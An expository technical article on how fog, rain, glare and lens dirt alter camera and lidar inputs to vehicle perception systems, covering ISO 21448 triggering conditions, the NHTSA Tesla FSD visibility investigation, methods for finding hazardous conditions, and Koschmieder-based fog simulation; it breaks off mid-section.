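# Modelling weather, lighting and sensor degradation in the inputs of perception systems

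## What a perception input distribution is and how weather, light and dirt change it

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle, drone or robot that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings: a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a lane marking on the left, a red light. Most rely on neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of labelled examples. Their output depends on the sensor data, which vary with the weather, the light and the state of the sensor. Fog hides distant cars, a low sun can wash out half an image, and mud on the lens can cover a cyclist completely.

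Weather, light and dirt can create hazards even when no part is broken. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a fault. It lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the causes of the second kind. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, also covers hazards that arise without a fault.

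A perception system's input distribution gives the probability of each possible sensor input when the system is in use. An engineer needs to know this distribution to state how reliable the system is under varying weather, light and dirt. The same network could fail rarely in a taxi fleet in Phoenix but often in a snowplough in Tromsø, because the input distributions differ.

### From the scene to the neural network

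A camera image goes through several steps before it reaches a network, and weather, darkness and dirt affect it at different steps. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for vehicle cameras of any make.

The sun or a lamp lights an object, and the object reflects some of that light towards the camera. Darkness and low sun change the image at this stage. The light then crosses the air, where fog droplets, rain, snowflakes and dust scatter part of it out of the line of sight and scatter stray light in. Objects look paler the farther they are from the camera, because the light crosses more air.

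Next the light reaches the outer surface of the optics, which may be the lens itself or a window in front of it. This surface can have mud, water drops, ice or scratches on it. Fog hides a distant car more than a near one, but a patch of mud covers the same part of the image however far away the objects behind it are, and this difference matters for simulation.

The image sensor sits behind the lens and is a chip with thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. The elements measure brightness but not colour, so colour filters cover them, usually in blocks of one red, one blue and two green (the Bayer pattern). Car cameras often use variants with some clear filters. A readout circuit turns the measured light into numbers, line by line in many chips. Noise enters at the chip. At night, few photons reach each element, and their number varies by chance from one pixel to the next.

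An image signal processor then works out full colour for every pixel, reduces the number of bits, corrects colour and tone, suppresses noise and often compresses the result. The network receives the image only after this processing. A wrong white balance or blocky compression comes from the processing, not the weather.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, group image degradations by whether they arise in the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, or data transfer. They put lens obstruction under the sensor in their list of individual degradations but under the environment in their summary of groups. Dirt fits both, since it comes from outside and ends up on the optics. The grouping is still useful because degradations that look similar can behave differently. Defocus, camera motion during exposure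 and strong noise suppression all soften an image, but defocus depends on distance and motion blur on speed, while the softness from processing is often uniform across the frame, so a detector that copes with one of them may fail on another.

The chain also has a feedback loop, in which control software uses each finished image to adjust the sensor for the next one, mainly how long it collects light and how much it amplifies the signal. A single outside condition can therefore change the data in several ways. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of poor light. The camera can open its aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus, collect light for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or raise its sensitivity, which adds noise. Reducing one of these effects usually makes another worse. Simulating poor light by only darkening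 a daytime photograph adds none of these effects.

A lidar, unlike a camera, supplies its own light. It sends out short laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away. The returns form a point cloud, a sparse set of 3D positions, each with a value for the strength of the returning light. Darkness is therefore much less of a problem for a lidar than for a camera, but particles in the air are a serious one. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* that a pulse that hits a droplet or a snowflake may return too early, which creates a point where there is no object, or may never return, which removes a point that should be there. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) reports measurements in which dense fog around the sensor produced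 a ring of false points close to it. Many lidars also rotate, and their moving parts can wear. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that these parts can also suffer in extreme cold, when the lubricant performs badly.

### Conditions and pixels

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which an automated system should work. The vocabulary standard ISO 14812 gives an example in its entry for *operational design domain*: access-controlled freeways, low-speed traffic, fair weather and well-maintained roads with good lane markings. An ODD of this kind lists the conditions it includes but not how often each one occurs.

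Adding those frequencies gives a distribution over conditions, such as the share of driving done in rain, at dusk, or in both. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) insist on separating this from the distribution over raw sensor data, such as pixels or lidar points. People define the conditions in words and physical quantities, but the network receives sensor data, so the distribution over that data is the input distribution in the literal sense.

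The condition distribution and the input distribution are linked, since more rain on the road means more rainy images. But the input distribution can also change while the world in front of the sensor stays the same, as happens when the sensor ages. Two sensors on one car share a condition distribution, but their data respond to it quite differently. In a calculation of signal loss over 200 metres in *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), fog weakened a lidar signal considerably but left a radar signal largely unaffected.

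Engineers use weather categories because there are too many possible images to estimate the pixel distribution directly. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 7.6 million digits. Nearly all of these images are static, and an engineer would have to find the tiny fraction that real driving produces and assign a probability to each image in it.

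Even a covariance matrix, a crude summary that records only how each pair of pixel values varies together, is too large for images of this size. It would need about 10^13 parameters, according to *LAPLEX* (2026), so the paper's experiment used a heavily simplified version with 13.6 million parameters, fitted to 800 images.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021) aims to fit a probability density to inputs recorded in operation. Kernel density estimation, a common way to do this, places a small hill of probability on every recorded example and adds the hills up. With images, the width of the hills is hard to choose, and storing and searching the examples takes a lot of memory and computation. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), a network first compresses each image to a much shorter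 list of numbers, and the density is estimated from those lists.

Compression makes the estimate feasible, but the compressed numbers have no units, so nobody can look up in a meteorological archive how often one of them exceeds a given value.

Engineers therefore usually describe conditions with a few quantities that people already measure, and simulate how those affect the pixels. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft of a standard format for ODDs, divides environmental conditions into air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination and connectivity. Connectivity doesn't affect an image, and the other conditions can be described with a handful of numbers instead of three million.

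Abrecht and colleagues regard the possibilities at pixel level as "practically infinite" and conclude that any description of conditions can only be coarse. They also consider it practically impossible to list every property of the world that matters. Two evenings with the same rain rate and the same light can still produce quite different images, for instance because one road surface reflects headlights strongly and the other does not. This is one reason they recommend collecting data on real roads, which captures such details without anyone having to specify them.

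### A clean input, a condition and a severity

A simple model connects the two distributions. Take a clean input x, such as a photograph of a junction on a clear day. Choose a condition c, such as fog, and a severity s, which says how strong the condition is. A function called the corruption operator turns these into a degraded input:

C(x; c, s)

The familiar form of this approach comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which defines a set of functions that corrupt clean images and gives each function a probability that approximates its real-world frequency. *RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023) adds a continuous severity with two requirements. At severity zero, the function must return the clean image unchanged, so C(x; c, 0) = x. As severity rises, the result must resemble the original less and less.

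The severity parameter is the physical or image quantity used as s, such as a rain rate of 10 millimetres per hour. Rain rate meets the requirement because zero means dry. Visibility decreases as fog thickens, so fog models often use the extinction coefficient instead. This is the rate, per metre, at which the air removes light from a beam, and it is zero in perfectly clear air.

A severity level is a step on the scale of a benchmark (a standard test set for comparing networks), such as "fog, level 3" on a scale from 1 to 5. Levels have no fixed physical meaning, and Becker and colleagues found that a nominal level 3 can be barely measurable in one software package and severe in another. Drenkow and Unberath also object to such scales because real severity varies continuously and the usual tests treat all levels as equally likely. Safety engineers use "severity" on its own to mean the harm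 an accident does. In that sense, a child on the road is a high-severity case even in light drizzle.

What remains is a joint probability p(c, s), which covers both how often a condition occurs and how strong it is when it does. It splits into two factors:

p(c, s) = p(c) × p(s | c)

If it rains during 8 per cent of driving time, and the rain exceeds 10 millimetres per hour during 5 per cent of that rainy time, then rain this heavy occurs during 0.4 per cent of all driving time. A program can approximate the input distribution by repeatedly drawing a clean image, drawing a condition and a severity from p(c, s), and applying C to the image.

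When several conditions occur together, c stands for the combination and s for a list of severities. Drenkow and colleagues draw all the severities from one joint model, so that noise can accompany low light, and then apply the operators one after another. The order should follow the path of the light, so fog comes before sensor noise. The reverse order would apply fog to the noise as well, which does not happen in a real camera.

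One weakness of the model is that it draws the clean scene x independently of the weather. Drenkow and Unberath do this on purpose, arranging the objects in their artificial scenes before they choose any image conditions. On a real street, though, when it rains, people open umbrellas, drivers turn on their headlights and some cyclists stay home. Adding rain to a picture of a sunny afternoon doesn't make these other changes.

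Someone using the model has to settle three unknowns. The first is whether the operator is realistic, meaning that simulated fog affects a network as real fog would. The second is the range of severities for each condition, and the units they are measured in. The third is the frequency of each condition. All three are needed. A perfect record of rainfall is of little use if simulated rain affects the network very differently from real rain, and a faithful simulation of a dirty lens cannot give a failure rate without data on how often lenses get dirty.

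Exposure is either the share of operating time in which a condition holds or the number of times it occurs per hour. (It is unrelated to a camera's exposure time.) An episode is one continuous occurrence of a condition, such as a single fog bank or the period from when mud hits a lens until someone cleans it. A vehicle that operates for 2,000 hours a year and passes through 80 fog banks, each for half an hour, spends 40 hours in fog. Its exposure to fog is therefore 2 per cent of operating time, or 0.04 episodes per hour.

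Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on how the system fails. The share of time suits a system that might err at any moment in fog, while the number of episodes suits one that fails, if at all, when it first enters the fog. Counting episodes also helps avoid overstating the evidence. At 30 images per second, a camera records 54,000 images in one half-hour fog bank, but they show the same fog on the same stretch of road, so they provide far less evidence about fog in general than 54,000 separate encounters would.

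## Triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and how they are found

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a camera chip that stops working or a software error that corrupts a braking command. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, such as low sun dazzling a working camera. Its introduction lists causes of these hazards, including a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or the environment. It describes these two causes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

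ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The standard applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from level 1, where the system helps with steering or speed, to level 5, where the car needs no human driver. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and harm directly from the technology, such as an eye injury from a lidar beam. The first full edition, from 2022, replaced a preliminary specification from 2019. A catalogue entry lists the standard as published and mentions no revision.

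### From a condition to a crash

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, the designers never considered coloured lane markings. The performance is insufficient if the system cannot do what the designers wanted, for instance because its camera picks up too little in the dark.

A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that exposes a weakness in the system and so starts a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers conditions that leave the vehicle unable to prevent, detect or mitigate a foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

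Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), gives the example of a lane-keeping system on a wet road. Reflections in the water are indistinguishable from painted lines in the camera image, so the software places a lane marking to one side of its real position. This is a misperception, an output that differs from the true state of the scene. The car follows the misplaced marking and leaves its lane, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

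Whether something is a triggering condition therefore depends on the system. Sun glare may be one for a car that relies on cameras but not for a car that relies on lidar, and it stops being one if an update removes the system's weakness to glare. A triggering condition need not be an extreme value, as Zhu points out. Engineers call a condition a *potential* triggering condition until they have established that it sets off the system's reaction.

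ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Light rain in which a system has passed all its tests is known and not hazardous. Low sun that stops the system from detecting pedestrians is known and hazardous, and the developers can respond by improving the system or restricting its use. The other two areas contain scenarios, hazardous and not, that nobody has thought of or met in a test. The developers have to show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They can fix the weakness behind an unknown hazardous scenario only after they find its triggering condition, which makes the scenario known.

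Under Clause 7 of the standard, developers analyse potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, with separate subclauses for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse. They then estimate whether the system's response to the conditions is acceptable. Sometimes they can decide this without testing. Zhu describes a system whose detection algorithm has a known high failure rate in rain and whose operational design domain includes a very rainy region. Experts can judge this system's response to rain unacceptable and change the algorithm or the domain before running any tests.

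Developers test the other conditions, which later clauses cover. If the system fails a test that contains a potential triggering condition, the condition counts as confirmed. The developers then estimate the risk from the severity of the failure and how often the scenario occurs, and compare the total with a limit they set beforehand.

The standard leaves the method of searching for triggering conditions largely open. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard's list of scenario factors as non-exhaustive and says the standard gives no concrete method for identifying new triggering conditions. The annexes contain analysis techniques, but Zhu argues that most of them help only after someone has found the conditions. For example, a cause tree can link sudden braking to a misclassified object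 and then to a low-hanging branch, but only if someone has already thought of the branch.

ISO 21448 recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for finding triggering conditions. In STPA, experts start from an unsafe control command, such as a missing command to brake, and look for what could lead to it. Zhu objects that countless scenarios could lead to a missing braking command and that STPA gives experts little help in choosing among them, so they end up brainstorming a few similar ones.

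ISO 21448 also supplies no figures for how often fog, glare or dirt occur. Developers have to estimate exposure themselves.

### A real case: Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

An investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows the whole chain on public roads. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that a human must supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

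NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it closed the evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), includes nine crashes, one of them fatal.

In ISO 21448 terms, the triggering conditions were glare and airborne particles, which exposed weaknesses in both perception and degradation detection. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. A supervising driver could in principle compensate for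 a missed vehicle, but a late warning leaves little time to do so.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, but it would not necessarily have prevented them.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period.

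The count of nine crashes also depends on the definition of reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, limits the term to circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may clear darkness. The nine crashes are therefore not a count of every FSD crash in bad weather or at night.

In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what an engineer would need to model the conditions, including the distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare, and the time between the view first becoming obscured and the warning. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. At the time of the letter, the engineering analysis was still under way and NHTSA was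 calling the defect "alleged".

Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes also requires knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. The mileage requested in the letter is broken down by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

Any list of difficult conditions would include glare and fog. The case suggests that developers need to find such conditions and also know how the whole system responds to them, including the part meant to detect the problem. The search methods below differ in how far they go beyond listing conditions.

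### Guide words

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. Engineers divide a plant into parts, list the properties of each part, such as flow or temperature, and combine each property with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less". For "less flow", they ask what could reduce the flow and what would happen then. Because the set is fixed, they have to consider deviations they might otherwise skip.

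Zendel and colleagues adapted this technique to computer vision as CV-HAZOP, applying the guide words to each stage of imaging. For the light source, "more" suggests a low sun and "less" night. For the transparency of the air, "less" suggests fog, smoke or dust. For the lens, "part of" suggests a patch of mud. The method suits weather, light and dirt well because it follows the path of the light, and it can identify conditions that no test car has met.

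The method produces conditions only for the stages and properties that analysts have listed. Each guide word changes one property at a time, so finding combinations, such as a dirty lens in low sun, takes a further step. Analysts can use the method to identify reduced contrast as a possible effect of fog, but not to determine whether a particular network will then miss a pedestrian.

Zhu applies guide words to the car's movements instead of to the image. Experts start from a short driving scene and list what the car should do in it, such as keep its lane and its speed. They use guide words such as "too late", "too little" and "falsified" to turn these into unintended manoeuvres, and keep the hazardous ones. They then fill in a table with the elements of the scene along one side and the parts of the driving system along the other. In each cell, they ask whether that element could make that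 part fail and so cause the hazardous manoeuvre.

In one scene, the car passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, and the hazardous manoeuvre is an unintended stop. The experts noted that the camera might detect the cyclist too late if the clothing contrasted little with the background, and that a slope could cause multiple radar reflections, which the system might mistake for an object in its path.

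Zhu tried the method in four workshops in 2022 with 16 developers and test engineers. They worked on ten scenes from 192 minutes of video, which Volkswagen had recorded on a manual drive through Hamburg, and found 122 difficult conditions. Zhu sorted these into eight groups:

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Feature or status of an object | 29 |
| Behaviour of road users | 25 |
| Ambiguous traffic guidance | 19 |
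| Occlusion | 18 |
| Road condition | 11 |
| Atmosphere | 9 |
| Fixed roadside structures | 6 |
| Radio connection to other vehicles or infrastructure | 5 |

Only nine of the 122 concern the atmosphere, probably in part because the experts worked from a few hours of video from one city, with few kinds of weather. They could change features of a scene, such as the cyclist's clothing, but they started from what the video showed. Anyone using the method to look for weather conditions should choose scenes with fog, snow and low sun from the start.

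Only 15 of the 122 conditions came up in more than one scene. Zhu takes this as a sign that analysing each scene in detail works, because it brings out conditions specific to that scene. The small overlap also suggests that the list was far from complete. If nearly every scene contributes conditions found in no other, an eleventh scene would probably add more. The eight groups did recur across scenes, but a test engineer needs the individual conditions. Zhu accepts that nobody can prove such a list complete and says more scenes would be needed to show whether the number of new conditions levels off.

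The driving scenes may not be necessary. In the fourth workshop, the experts found 20 conditions in a scene, then 43 using the table without a scene in a separate session planned to last only 20 minutes. These counts do not measure how useful the conditions were. One participant praised the method for bringing out conditions that involve the behaviour of others, while another found it complicated for a simple situation and would have preferred to brainstorm first.

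### An ontology of sources and stages

In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the things in a field, their properties and the relations between them. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) build one ontology of the things that can disturb perception and another of the stages of perception.

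The ontology of disturbances has three main classes. Interactive entities are things the car must recognise, such as pedestrians and kerbs. Disturbing entities are things it should ignore, such as leaves and litter. Environmental modifications, such as rain and sunlight, change the surroundings as a whole. The ontology of stages divides a lidar's work into emission of the pulse, its passage through the air, its reflection, its reception and, finally, recognition. For a camera, the only stage before recognition is receiving light.

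The analyst then pairs each property of a disturbance with each property of a stage and assumes the worst case. For example, a surface that reflects very little light greatly weakens the returning lidar pulse, so a dark carton on the road is a potential triggering condition. The ontology also records relations between disturbances, such as rainwater on a road surface reflecting the sun, so the method can produce some combinations of disturbances. Finally, the analyst uses judgement rather than measured frequencies to rate each condition on two four-step scales, one for how likely the worst case is and one for how critical its effect would be.

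Xing and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving road sweeper with one camera and two lidars. The camera recognised pedestrians and cyclists, the lidars detected other obstacles and kerbs, and the software did not combine the camera and lidar data. The team identified 87 potential triggering conditions from seven types of disturbance. After checking that the sweeper behaved correctly with ordinary obstacles and pedestrians, they staged 20 of these conditions with real objects on a campus road.

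Fifteen of the 20 conditions led to unexpected behaviour. Eight of these were risky:

- Two made the lidar miss an obstacle. The text of the paper reports collisions, while its table of results reports near collisions in which the safety driver stepped in.
- Six led to a wrong classification. In most of these the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian, the lidar registered a stationary obstacle, and the sweeper tried to drive around a person who might have moved.

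Five more conditions made the sweeper hesitate in front of a pedestrian, and two changed its behaviour without creating a hazard.

Six of the 20 conditions involved light, water or dirt, and four of those six had an effect. Water drops on the lidar cover bent the laser beams and caused one of the two missed obstacles. Strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall and fallen leaves on the camera both led to risky behaviour. Water drops on the camera made the sweeper hesitate. A street lamp behind a pedestrian and leaves on the lidar had no reported effect.

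Leaves on its camera stopped the sweeper from recognising pedestrians, but it drove on as normal because it had no effective way to check whether its sensors were working. The NHTSA investigation concerns a similar weakness in a much more advanced system.

The tests show that the method can find conditions that matter for a real vehicle. The 40 per cent figure cannot be applied to all 87 conditions, because the team picked 20 that it considered typical. It also used only one test case for each condition, so the probability of failure cannot be estimated from the results. The sweeper is slow and uses its sensors for separate tasks, which is an old-fashioned design. A car that combines camera and lidar data might have coped with several of the cases.

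The ontology contains only the disturbances and relations that Xing and colleagues put in it. It describes recognition in general terms, such as missing or misleading features, because they consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical. It would therefore not include a failure that comes from the training data of one particular network. The conditions are also described in words without quantities, so a tester who reads "Water droplets cover the LiDAR" does not know how many drops to apply. The team names this lack of quantities as an open problem.

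### Searching in recorded data

Recordings from test drives can contain conditions that the experts who use guide words and ontologies did not imagine. One way to use these recordings is to examine moments when something went wrong. Volkswagen ran automated prototypes in Hamburg in 2019, and Zhu built software that reconstructs the situations in which a safety driver had to take over. The software corrects errors in the recorded objects, removes irrelevant ones and writes a file for a simulator. In one left turn, it reduced 163 recorded objects to the three relevant ones.

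This works well for conflicts between road users. But the file, as Zhu describes it, contains the road network, the objects and their paths. If glare caused the takeover, the simulation would reproduce the traffic but not the glare, unless someone added it.

Two papers from Bosch use a Bayesian network instead. This is a model of how several uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead to it. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of the matching table entries:

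Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ Pr(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

In an example with invented numbers, a network links rain to a wet road, and a wet road to a missed object. It rains 10 per cent of the time. The road is wet 90 per cent of the time when it rains and 10 per cent when it does not, so it is wet 18 per cent of the time overall. The sensor misses 6 per cent of objects on a wet road and 2 per cent on a dry one. If objects are equally common on wet and dry roads, the sensor misses 0.18 × 6 + 0.82 × 2 = 2.72 per cent of all objects.

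An engineer can also use the network to find which conditions are common when the sensor fails, as well as how often it fails in each condition. Wet roads, for example, account for 1.08 of those 2.72 percentage points, so about 40 per cent of all misses happen on wet roads.

*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes a model for which two lidar experts drew arrows to show which factors influence others, and a program filled in the probability tables from data. In the model, weather affects the state of the road and the illumination. Both of these affect reflections, which affect whether the lidar system misses an object. The experts also included occlusion (something hides part of the object) and truncation (part of the object lies outside the field of view). The program calculated the table entries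 by counting. For example, if the system missed 100 of 400 largely hidden objects, the entry would be 0.25.

The data came from four lidars on the roof of a car driven mostly on highways around Stuttgart. Adee and colleagues divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and filled in a separate set of tables for each cell. The system missed more distant objects than close ones, and more largely hidden objects than fully visible ones. Given only one condition, such as the weather, the network predicted misses with 72 to 76 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how well a constant guess would have done.

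The paper also reports that table entries for rare conditions, such as tunnel lighting, are unreliable because the data contains few examples of them. Engineers can add artificial examples, but the probabilities then no longer match those on the road.

Such a network covers only the conditions that experts put into it. In the later paper, Adee and colleagues used the network's failures to look for others. They filled in the tables from 80 per cent of the data and applied them to the remaining 20 per cent. For each object in this test set, they looked up the network's probability for the observed result and calculated a p-value, here roughly the share of training examples with a result at least as improbable. If more than 5 per cent of the objects in a scene had a p-value below 5 per cent, the scene went to the experts.

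Suppose the network gives a very low probability that the lidar system will miss a fully visible object in good weather. If the system still misses three such cars in a scene with 20 objects, all three may count as rare results. Because they make up 15 per cent of the objects, an expert examines the scene for factors missing from the network.

On average, the test selected 3.7 per cent of the scenes, few enough to inspect by hand. In one run, the experts looked at 62 scenes with surprising results for missed objects. They suggested a new condition in 33 and found no explanation in the other 29. Their suggestions included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer, as well as errors in the labels.

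The team then added some of the suggestions to the network to see whether it explained the data better. Adding traffic density reduced the number of surprising scenes by about 25 per cent for missed objects and about 50 per cent for occlusion, and the experts accepted it as a new triggering condition. Adding whether other vehicles were parked or moving made the result worse, so they rejected it. Distinguishing highways from urban roads helped slightly, but the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from urban roads, too few for a conclusion.

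Traffic density was proposed and confirmed using the same recordings, so a test on new recordings would be stronger evidence. Still, the method gives a measurable reason to accept or reject a proposed condition, which the workshops in Hamburg did not. However, it can only test conditions that are labelled in the data. The experts noticed cars on trailers, for example, but could not check their effect because the data had no label for them.

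None of the ten suggestions concerned weather, light or dirt. One reason may be that the experts had already put weather and illumination into the network. Another is that the method detects scenes that are surprising relative to the training data. If dirt had covered one lidar during the whole recording, the extra misses would have counted as normal in the tables, and no scene would have stood out. The method also cannot find a condition that never occurred during the recordings, such as dense fog or freezing rain. Adee and colleagues warn that an accepted condition may not itself cause the misses. For example, a third factor that nobody has identified could explain a link between dense traffic and missed objects.

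## How fog, rain, snow and dust are modelled for cameras and lidar

A corruption operator for fog, rain, snow or dust calculates how particles in the air would have changed the light on its way to the sensor. Fog in a camera image is the simplest case, because the droplets are too small and numerous to appear individually.

### Fog in a camera image

Koschmieder's law, named after a German meteorologist, adds the object's weakened light to the daylight that the fog scatters into the line of sight:

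I = J t + A (1 − t), where t = exp(−β d)

I is the brightness of a pixel in fog, and J is its brightness in clear air. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog too deep to see through, which is roughly the brightness of the sky at the horizon. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d (in metres) from the camera to the object and on the extinction coefficient β (per metre). For a colour image, the program repeats the calculation for red, green and blue.

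Suppose a black car has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, the atmospheric light is 200, and β is 0.06 per metre. The car's brightness in the foggy image is 101 at 10 metres, 160 at 25 metres and 191 at 50 metres. The car is 180 steps darker than the horizon in clear air, but only 9 steps darker at 50 metres in this fog.

Subtracting A from both sides of the law shows why:

I − A = (J − A) t

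The difference between an object and the foggy background shrinks by the factor t. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* defines the meteorological optical range (MOR) as the length of air over which a beam of light falls to 5 per cent of its original strength. Setting exp(−β × MOR) equal to 0.05 gives

MOR = ln 20 / β = 2.996 / β, or about 3 / β

At β = 0.06 the MOR is therefore 50 metres, and an object at that distance keeps 5 per cent of its contrast. Meteorologists define fog as an MOR below 1 kilometre, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003.

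IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry for marine navigation, also describes an older measure of visibility, with a threshold of 2 per cent instead of 5. The conversion is then 3.9 / β, so the same fog has a visibility of 65 metres instead of 50. An engineer who takes visibilities from an archive has to check which threshold applies.

### The depth map

The law requires a distance for every pixel. An ordinary photograph does not contain distances, so the program also needs a depth map, an image that stores distances instead of colours.

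Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from a stereo camera. The distances estimated from the shift between the camera's two images have large holes and errors. The team divided each image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough reliable depth values. They gave every other patch the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour. A final filter smoothed the transmission while keeping the outlines of objects sharp.

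Errors in the depth map produce fog of the wrong thickness. If the edge of a nearby car is assigned the distance of the building behind it, the car gets a pale fringe. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reduces such errors by using the hand-drawn object outlines in Cityscapes to locate abrupt changes in depth. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids them by starting from computer-generated scenes, whose exact depth is known.

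The 2019 paper on synthetic scenes also notes that depth maps commonly store the perpendicular distance from the image plane, whereas the law uses the length of the light's path. The two are equal at the centre of the image, but for a pixel 45 degrees off centre, a depth of 30 metres means a path of 42 metres. At β = 0.06, a program that uses the depth instead of the path length calculates that 17 per cent of the object's light reaches the camera, when the correct figure is 8 per cent.

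### Where the fog law fails

Even with a perfect depth map, the usual simulation assumes that β and A are the same everywhere in the scene. In patchy fog, β varies. If a fog bank 50 metres thick begins 50 metres ahead of the camera, with β = 0.06 inside it and clear air in front of it, a lorry just behind the bank, 100 metres away, keeps 5 per cent of its contrast. Uniform fog with β = 0.03 would have the same effect on the lorry. But a car 45 metres away would keep all its contrast in the real scene and only 26 per cent in the simulated one. Sakaridis and colleagues accept this limit and argue that uniform fog still approximates real fog well as long as the transmission is accurate.

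The second assumption fails at night because there is no even daylight for the fog to scatter. Headlights brighten the fog just ahead of the car, and street lamps have haloes. The fog's brightness depends on where the lamps are and where they point, so a single value of A cannot describe it. Sakaridis and colleagues limit their method to daytime for this reason.

Sunny photographs also cause problems, because their hard shadows and strong contrasts remain after the program adds fog, whereas real fog would have softened the sunlight. The team therefore kept only images with an overcast sky in which the program had taken A from a sky pixel. Of 3,475 finely labelled images, 550 met both conditions. The team made another 20,000 foggy images without this selection, so a large part of the dataset contains the errors that the selection was meant to prevent.

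Koschmieder's law applies to amounts of light. Once a camera has corrected a photograph's tones, the pixel values are no longer proportional to light, so applying the law directly to them gives only an approximation.

### Fog in a lidar point cloud

A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, on the way to the object and back. The fog therefore multiplies the return from an object at distance R by exp(−2αR), where α is the extinction coefficient. (Lidar papers usually use α for extinction and keep β for backscatter, the light that fog returns towards the sensor.) At a distance equal to the MOR, this factor is 0.05 × 0.05, so the lidar receives 0.25 per cent of the light it would receive from the same object in clear air. A camera at the same place would still receive 5 per cent of the object's light.

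The droplets also send some light straight back. A lidar that reports one distance per pulse usually takes the strongest echo, and in dense fog that echo can come from the fog itself.

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, simulate both effects. Their program needs a point cloud from clear weather, the extinction and backscatter coefficients of the fog, the length of the laser pulse and the reflectivity of the objects. For each point, it does the following:

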